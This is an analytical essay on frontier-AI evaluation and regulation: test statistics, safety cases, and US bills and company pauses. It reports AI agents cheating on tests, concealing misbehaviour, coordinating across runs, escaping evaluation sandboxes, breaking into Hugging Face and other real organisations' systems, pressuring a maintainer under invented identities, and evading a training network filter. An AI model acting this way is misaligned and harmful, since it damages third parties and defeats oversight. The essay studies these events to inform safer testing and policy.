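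A real attacker has to combine dozens of such skills across many machines, and a model can be good at each skill but still fail to carry out a whole attack. UK AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from beginning to end. One range, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from a first survey of a company's network to complete control of it. UK AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

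The range is easier to attack than most real targets because nobody defends the network, some common security tools are missing, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once inside, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack concerns well-defended systems, so this result can't be used to determine whether a model has crossed it.

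Failed tests also need careful interpretation. Mythos Preview did not complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around the technology that runs industrial plants. It got stuck among the network's ordinary office computers, so its failure shows very little about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

### Access and best performance

An examiner who uses a model as an ordinary customer mostly learns how well its safeguards block requests. Testing what the model itself can do requires a version without those safeguards. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risks and let METR read the model's raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

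In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information.

Testers also need access to the right version. In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, with the same name, finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. If an authority had approved the model by name, its approval would have been out of date within weeks. A certificate should therefore identify the exact version and lapse when the developer trains it further.

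*Elicitation* means drawing out a model's best performance by giving it suitable instructions, tools and enough computing power to use them. UK AISI let each attempt on its ranges use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. An attacker who used more tokens could probably get better results than those published.

For its narrow tasks, UK AISI sometimes sets a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens. The institute deliberately understates what the newest models can do so that it can compare them with older ones and track progress from year to year. A regulator deciding whether a model is dangerous needs the result from the higher limit.

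Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, warns that as models get better at telling tests from real use, dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

### What ten runs can show

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. This is the 95 per cent confidence interval, which statisticians usually give as the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. If the true rate were just under 7 per cent, the model would succeed three or more times in only about one in 40 sets of ten attempts. If the true rate were about 65 per cent, three or fewer successes would be equally rare.

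When a model fails every attempt, only the upper limit on its success rate matters. A model with success rate *p* fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent. For large *n*, the limit is about 3/*n*.

| Result | True success rates that fit it |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | about 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | about 26% to 88% |
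| 0 of 10 | up to about 26% |
| 0 of 300 | up to about 1% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely. If the versions were equally good and nine successes fell at random among their twenty attempts, a gap of three or more would appear about 37 per cent of the time. The runs on "The Last Ones" are therefore weak evidence that the newer version was better. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", which the older one could not, and this is stronger evidence.

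The length of the attack also magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose that every step had the same independent chance of success and that one failure ended the attempt. A model that succeeded at 96.3 per cent of steps would finish all 32 three times in ten, rising to six times in ten at 98.4 per cent. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can try again, but this calculation shows how a slightly more reliable model can suddenly finish an attack that its predecessor could not. The average number of steps completed gives earlier warning than the number of completed attacks.

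An attacker who can fail without consequence doesn't need a reliable model. For a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the low end of the interval is a 7 per cent success rate. Even at that rate, it would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. At 30 per cent, it would almost certainly succeed at least once. Defenders could prevent repeated attempts by shutting out an intruder after the first failure, which is one reason UK AISI plans ranges with active defence.

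Ten failures in ten attempts would have been compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1 per cent, UK AISI would have to run 300 attempts without a success, using up to 30 billion tokens. A limit of 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 attempts. Even a safeguard that fails 1 per cent of the time would fail 10,000 times in a million uses.

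In *red-teaming*, testers keep changing their approach until the model fails. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) argues that this is a good way to discover weaknesses but not a reliable way to measure how often they appear. Its method is to repeat the same prompts many times and count the failures. A regulator needs both methods because attackers will look for the worst failures and ordinary users will run into the common ones.

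All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. They also apply only to the network that the examiners built, so 300 failures against that network do not show that a model would fail against another.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced three different time horizons from a single set of runs, depending on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated at a higher rate than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as getting a better score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model accessed hidden code that set out the expected answer.

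| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest value puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos.

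The right way to score cheating depends on the threat. If examiners are worried that a model could do AI research unaided, it makes sense to count cheating as failure, since copying an answer does not produce a better model. If they are worried that it could break out of a secure computer system, finding a hole in the test environment is close to the ability they are looking for, and a score of zero would hide it. Examiners could avoid the choice by publishing two numbers, one for tasks the model solved as intended and one for tasks where it got around the rules.

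Leaving out the disputed attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. This is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. All three values also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected.

Part of the trouble is that the tests are too easy for the strongest models. METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and about a day, so any estimate of several days extrapolates beyond the data. When a model succeeds at almost everything, there are too few failures to show the limit of its ability. UK AISI had the same problem in May. Only six of its narrow tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the low token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once UK AISI removed the limit. Few experts had timed themselves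 on these six tasks, so the estimates of how long people take are least certain for the tasks that matter most in measuring strong models.

METR did not consider any of its three values a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. The judgment was probably reasonable, but it depended partly on OpenAI and partly on the assumption that progress had continued at its usual pace. The trend cannot reveal a sudden jump, which is what an independent test most needs to detect.

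### Tests that caused harm

Examiners can't measure hacking ability without letting a model attack something. In 2026, models attacked real targets during tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI.

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to learn what the models could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have had no known solution. Agents that were stuck rarely gave up. They left messages for agents in other runs, shared what they found, reached the internet and looked for answers on other companies' systems. Of the tasks discussed in these messages, 93 per cent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

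Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An authority that tested such models on its own computers would have to prevent them from accessing its security monitoring systems.

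None of this improved the agents' scores. Many had already got the expected answer by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to check how they had found it, but OpenAI's grader did not.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the test earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. In early July, the security team repaired the affected service without realising that the agents had been working together, and testing resumed. OpenAI also had software that reads models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but was not using it on these evaluations. The company says the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

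These events weaken an argument METR made the day before the June alert. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported this, because it suggested the company would also notice worse tendencies. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR was writing mainly about OpenAI's monitoring of models in internal use, and a different, unreleased model did most of the hacking in July. Even so, monitoring is evidence of safety only for the activity it covers, and only if somebody acts on the alerts.

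OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the warnings in May and June were outside their remit.

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which its models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open, so the models at first mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In the most serious case, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another,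 a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The first two organisations that Anthropic was able to contact had not noticed anything.

The newest of the three models stopped when it recognised that its target was real, while the oldest carried on. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. An examiner who picked 300 of those runs at random would have had just over a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of the break-ins. A rate this low is also weak evidence about other conditions, as UK AISI found in the same month.

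For one evaluation, UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five of that model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the person in charge to accept it. A human reviewer refused. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, and it ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert. But it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

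Agents in UK AISI's and OpenAI's runs also made the statistics less reliable, because their actions in one run affected others. In one UK AISI run, an agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries between runs that were supposed to be separate. The usual formulas assume that runs are independent, so here they make the result look more certain than it is.

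UK AISI and OpenAI both concluded that tasks which seemed impossible had pushed the agents towards breaking the rules. In some of UK AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its limits, but in other runs agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. Examiners need harder tasks because the best models already get top scores on the old ones, and they need to remove safeguards to see what a model can do, but both changes make an accident more likely. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when it tested them with the instructions and software of its ordinary product, but such a test doesn't measure the model on its own.

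Better containment can ease the dilemma without removing it. UK AISI now requires a reason for giving a model internet access, watches its tests as they run and checks that the tasks can be solved as intended. OpenAI requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol are trained or tested with tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

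### What a clean result leaves open

How reassuring it is when a well-run test finds nothing depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous beforehand, what share of dangerous models the test catches, and how often it raises a false alarm about a harmless one.

If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, the prior risk is 10 per cent. A test that flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 5 per cent of the harmless ones would catch 80 dangerous models and miss 20, while flagging 45 harmless models and clearing 855. Of the 875 models it clears, 20 would be dangerous, or 2.3 per cent. If the test caught only 40 per cent of the dangerous models, it would clear 60 of them along with the 855 harmless ones, and 6.6 per cent of the cleared models would be dangerous.

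| Share of dangerous models caught | Risk after a clean result | Risk after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 40% | 6.6% | 47% |

The better test cuts the risk by more than three quarters, the weaker one by only about a third. Slightly more than half of the models the weaker test flags are harmless, so developers of flagged models would have good reason to ask for a second examination.

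The risk that remains after a clean result depends as much on the starting risk as on the test. If half of all models were dangerous, a clean result on the better test would still leave a risk of 17 per cent. A clean report should therefore reassure an official less when the model is much more capable than any before it.

Nobody knows the true values for frontier models. Examiners could estimate the share of dangerous models that a test catches by training some models to have a known dangerous trait, then counting how many of them colleagues find without being told which they are. That would measure the test's performance only on dangers that somebody had thought to build in.

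Examiners often acknowledge the limits of these tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested models for a tendency to sabotage safety research and treats its results as "some evidence" that they lack one. It notes that it used a particular set of scenarios and that something outside them might trigger sabotage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term *evaluation gap* for the general problem that tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, gives two reasons for the gap: models can produce inflated scores, and test environments can differ from the places where people use the models.

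### Safety cases and observation after release

If no single test can show that a model is safe, examiners can ask for an argument that draws on several kinds of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but researchers have only recently begun to debate how to write them for frontier AI.

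The imaginary hacking model from the earlier sections can serve as an example. Its developer wants to offer it to 50 security firms, which would use it to look for flaws in their clients' networks. The developer can't argue that the model is too weak to do harm, because it has failed the capability test. The safety case has to rest on other claims:

- Only the 50 firms can use the model, and the developer has checked who they are.
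- Monitoring will detect an attack on a network whose owner has not agreed to it.
- The developer can cut off a customer before such an attack does serious damage.
- Nobody can steal the model's parameters.

Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a trial in which a testing team poses as a dishonest customer. An official can then see which claims to question and when the argument no longer holds. For example, all four claims would fail if the developer published the model's parameters, even though the model and its test scores would be the same.

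A safety case can be persuasive and wrong. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment for its cyber evaluations before its agents escaped, and a safety case written in June would probably have cited those checks. The developer usually writes the argument and chooses the evidence, so someone else has to look for what is missing.

More evidence also helps only if its errors differ from those of the existing evidence. Suppose a model with the 2.3 per cent risk from the example passes a second, equally good test. If the second test misses dangerous models for unrelated reasons, the risk falls to about 0.5 per cent. If it misses the same models as the first, the risk stays at 2.3 per cent however many times the examiners repeat it. A hacking test, a review of the developer's security and interviews with its staff are more useful together than three hacking tests.

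Examiners can also test a new model using records of how people used earlier ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes the openings of real conversations with earlier models, removes identifying details, has the new model write the next reply and checks the results. Examiners do not have to guess what users will ask, so they can find failures nobody had thought to test for. The method is harder to apply to agents that use tools, because examiners may have to recreate the files and websites the agent would have changed. It is also likely to miss uses that only become possible with the new model.

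After release, developers can monitor the model itself. A million uses without a particular kind of failure would put the upper limit on its rate at about three in a million, far lower than any examiner could practically establish before release. This works only for failures that somebody would notice and for uses like those already seen. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, to find out what drove the model's behaviour and how training led to it. METR would prefer independent researchers to do this work, or at least review it.

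Observation cannot replace testing where the first failure might be permanent, and it is most useful while a developer can still withdraw the model. That period may be short. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the most capable open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, was only 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. If that gap persists, by the time an authority has watched a closed model for six months, anyone may be able to download one about as capable.

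## Deciding what a result allows the authorities to do

When a test finds a dangerous ability, the developer decides how to respond unless a law gives someone else a say. AI companies in the United States mostly made that decision themselves in 2026, apart from the government's order against Anthropic in June.

### Company promises and pauses

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. But leads shrink when competition is fierce, so Anthropic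 is less likely to have to pause when it is under more pressure to cut corners.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI still paused some work later that year. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It kept its largest planned such run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards.

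The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The decision came after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set for it. The company acted on a test of the model's tendencies, before any customer was harmed.

But the companies chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to resume. They also kept releasing new models, as Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out. Anthropic brought out Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it first sold shares to the public. Its latest measures go further than the summer's. It has delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, no security incident forced it to.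 For 14 days after training a new model, it also won't use that model to research the abilities of the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Amodei hopes good practices will spread through competition. He asks people who take a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to superintelligence, Anthropic draws others into the race, and that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

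Amodei does not think setting an example is enough either. He wants the rules to be compulsory, as they are in aviation and medicine, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. President Trump and six chief executives signed an accord in September, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely about having internal and external auditors assess safety. Under the accord, an auditor who found a dangerous model could warn the company but not stop it.

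### From disclosure to a halt order

A law can attach five main consequences to a test result. They differ in how much they restrict the developer and in who has the burden of proof.

A duty of disclosure restricts the developer least. The developer has to tell an authority what happened, but nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, defines the "critical safety incidents" that concern its regulator. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists theft of a model's parameters or unauthorised access to them, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Of these, only harm from a catastrophic risk requires that somebody has already been harmed.

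Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, concerns trends more than incidents. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, to track how far AI systems research and develop later models on their own. Disclosure cannot block a safe model, so the only risk is that a dangerous one stays in use while officials read the report.

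Authorities can go further and order a developer to fix a safeguard, but an official or auditor must first show that it falls short of a standard. This works only if a standard exists. Such an order also tends to let dangerous models through, because the developer can fix the fault that the test found and leave others that the test missed.

A waiting period bars the developer from using or releasing a model for a set number of days, without anyone having to prove that it is safe or dangerous. Safe models therefore wait as long as dangerous ones, and a dangerous model can go ahead when the time is up unless somebody has found a reason to stop it. The delay is of little use unless examiners have access to the model in the meantime. A bill to create an AI Safety Board provides for 45 days of access. With enough computing power, examiners could use that time to repeat an attack several hundred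 times instead of ten, but they could not observe how customers use the model over a year.

Under a licensing system, the developer needs approval before it trains, uses or releases a model. It has to show that the model is safe enough, so if the test results are unclear, it can't go ahead. This makes the system more likely to hold back a safe model than to approve an unsafe one.

A halt order is a legally binding instruction to stop training, using or offering a model. The authority has to show that the model is dangerous, and most proposals also require the danger to be imminent. Dangerous models can therefore keep running while officials gather evidence. Officials also have reason to hesitate because the order may cut off hospitals and businesses that already depend on the model.

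### How much the burden of proof matters

The burden of proof can matter as much as the quality of the tests. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 models were dangerous, and the better of the two tests flagged 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Suppose examiners give every model two tests of this quality, whose errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models allowed | Harmless models stopped |
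|---|---|---|
| The authority must show danger, so it stops a model only if both tests flag it | 36 | about 2 |
| The developer must show safety, so a model goes ahead only if neither test flags it | 4 | about 88 |

Shifting the burden to developers keeps an additional 32 dangerous models out of use, but it also blocks more than 80 additional harmless ones. The merits of this tradeoff depend on which mistakes people can correct. A developer can release a harmless model later, though users lose its benefits in the meantime. Nobody can recall open weights, so it makes sense to ask for more proof of safety before a developer publishes them than before it offers the same model as a service.

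### The bills before Congress

Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier models in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent verifiers, government-recognised private bodies that check models and safety measures, would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. As they describe it, the licence covers release, so a developer might still use an unlicensed model in its own research.

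The SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors published a draft on 2 December, would cover that gap. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before developers use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful even when no official is watching, but paying damages afterwards cannot reverse a permanent loss.

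The bill would give the government two powers to act against a model. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the emergency power as a way to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". The routine power would let the government block a model that fails the standards even without an immediate danger, but unlike the emergency power, it would probably be subject to the bill's 18-month delay.

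Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills. It relies on independent verifiers and, according to Hashim and colleagues, sets no binding federal safety standards. The verifiers would probably have to judge a company largely by its own safety plan, so a strict plan would give the company more ways to fail than a vague one.

Trahan wrote the July version of the bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Its text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A model that can break into well-defended systems might well meet that definition. But the Commerce Secretary could use the bill's strongest power, to suspend or restrict a company's development, only if the risk was also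 "imminent", WLRN reports. The bill would also have given a new Under Secretary 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, so the verifiers could hardly have started work before then.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version of the bill that would preserve state laws that are stronger than the federal one. The July version would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

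Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give the authorities the clearest power to shut down AI systems, but under the narrowest conditions. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

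The bill would apply only to incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve a system that a company offers to others. Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, but it would probably not have covered that breach, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. An operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which excludes every model on the day it first goes on sale.

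Representative Pramila Jayapal would license AI companies as well as their models. Under her framework for a National AI Charter Act, Congress would decide whether any AI company valued at $1 billion or more may do business, and each approval would last ten years. High-risk systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities before release. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company". Congress also couldn't use a company's charter to respond to a test result as a regulator could use a model's licence, because it would review the charter only once in several generations of models.

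None of these bills will be easy to pass. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main bills with a Republican sponsor, and Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. The Democrats' new majorities are too small to override his veto without Republican votes.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests of a model's risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would also require testing, but it would make it much harder to stop a dangerous model than the other bills would.

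Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The law firm adds that none of the incidents the leading laboratories had recently disclosed came near either figure.

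The figures resemble those in the July FRONTIER Act. The main difference is how the government would get an order. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. A judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

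A requirement to consider only one side of the balance makes a dangerous model more likely to go ahead. A judge who knows little about AI would find it easier to weigh the company's precise estimate of lost revenue than the officials' uncertain forecast.

The court could also receive poor evidence. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they could certify their own qualifications, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

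Hashim does credit the draft with good rules on company security and with ways to handle automated AI research and failures of containment, which the July FRONTIER Act lacked. He thinks it came from a company that wanted to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it. Capricious government action is a real concern, and review by a judge is a reasonable answer to it. But a court could review a halt order after a few days instead of having to approve it first, and it could weigh the harm on both sides.

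Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said after the leak that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. On 30 November, Amodei published very different proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. Common Dreams reports that Bullock praised the essay but told readers to judge Anthropic by what it lobbies for, and said the October draft was the only federal bill the company had supported. If Anthropic backs one of the stronger bills in the new Congress, his criticism will be much weaker.

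### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei distinguishes using AI to help with research from what he calls *full recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. To keep developers from gradually moving from one to the other, he would make them wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models. Safety research would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

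How much the wait slows progress depends on how much the new model would speed up the work. Suppose its successor needs 120 days of work at the present pace. Staff and older models continue at that pace during the wait, and the new model then speeds up the remaining work. If the wait lasts *w* days and the new model multiplies the pace by *s*, the successor takes *w* + (120 − *w*)/*s* days.

| Wait | New model doubles the pace | New model raises the pace tenfold |
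|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 12 days |
| 14 days, as Anthropic now does | 67 days | 25 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 93 days |

The wait has the greatest effect when AI is speeding up research the most. A 60-day wait lengthens development by half if the new model doubles the pace of research, but makes it more than five times as long if the model raises the pace tenfold. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would hardly be noticeable if the pace only doubled.

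Progress can speed up despite the wait. During each new model's wait, the developer can use the previous model, which has finished its own, so each round starts at a faster pace. The pace of research on any day would depend on what models could do at least 60 days earlier. That would rule out an intelligence explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' strict sense, where capabilities go to infinity in finite time, but progress could still get faster every year. Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI made a similar complaint to TechCrunch, saying that the proposed waits were "too fast" and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

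Developers could also weaken the rule by releasing many slightly better models, none of them "much more capable" than the last, or by describing ordinary research as safety work. The second is possible because a model that is better at finding errors in another model's code is also a better programmer. An outsider who reads only the company's reports would have trouble noticing either. Amodei's proposed embedded evaluators, outside examiners with access close to that of an employee, would help because they could see what the models were doing.

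California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 would limit computing power instead. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, such a cap works well as long as better algorithms do not feed back too strongly into research. If the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, progress accelerates despite the cap. A cap is therefore least reliable against self-sustaining acceleration, where a waiting period helps most, so a legislature could use both.

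Inspectors can check a cap from chip counts and hours of use, which is an advantage. Amodei would rather have an agency such as CAISI block the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety, but he has not proposed numerical values. Although his rule targets the danger more directly, it would be subject to every weakness of the tests. For example, METR's three time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ widely.

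The SAFE AI Act would allow both approaches. CAISI could require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. It could also demand a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on growth would be hard to enforce with current tests. Suppose CAISI allowed a company's 50 per cent time horizon to double only every eight months. Starting from 16 hours, the company's best model could reach about 45 hours after a year, while a company that ignored the limit and doubled every four months would reach 128, less than three times as much. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol under its usual scoring ran from 5 to 40 hours, an eightfold range, so examiners could not reliably tell the two companies apart with one such test. Until examiners have better tests, limits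 on inputs would be easier to apply.

### A dangerous model before any attack

The proposals differ most clearly when a model has a dangerous ability that nobody has yet misused. Suppose a large American developer has spent $300 million on computing power to train a new model. Its tests show that the model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical for cyberattack. The developer's staff already use the model, and the company plans to release it in 30 days. Nobody has stolen it, and there is no sign that anyone is planning an attack.

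| Proposal | Who could stop the release? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy or the White House accord | The developer | The same day, if it wants to |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by withholding approval | At once, when licensing is in force |
| SAFE AI Act, first 18 months | The Commerce Secretary, if the danger is serious and immediate | Probably not until an attack is near |
| SAFE AI Act, after 18 months | The Commerce Secretary, if the model is unacceptably dangerous | Before release |
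| FRONTIER Act, with the trigger in the July version | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | Probably not until an attack is near |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody | After a reportable incident, and only once the model has earned enough |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department proves a near-term risk | After a court case, and probably not until an attack is near |
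| AI Safety Board bill | Nobody, through access alone | Examiners would have 45 days with the model |
| Amodei's principles | A regulator, if the risk is unacceptable | Before release |
| California's recommendations | Nobody, until they become law | January 2028 at the earliest for an ordinary law passed in 2027 |

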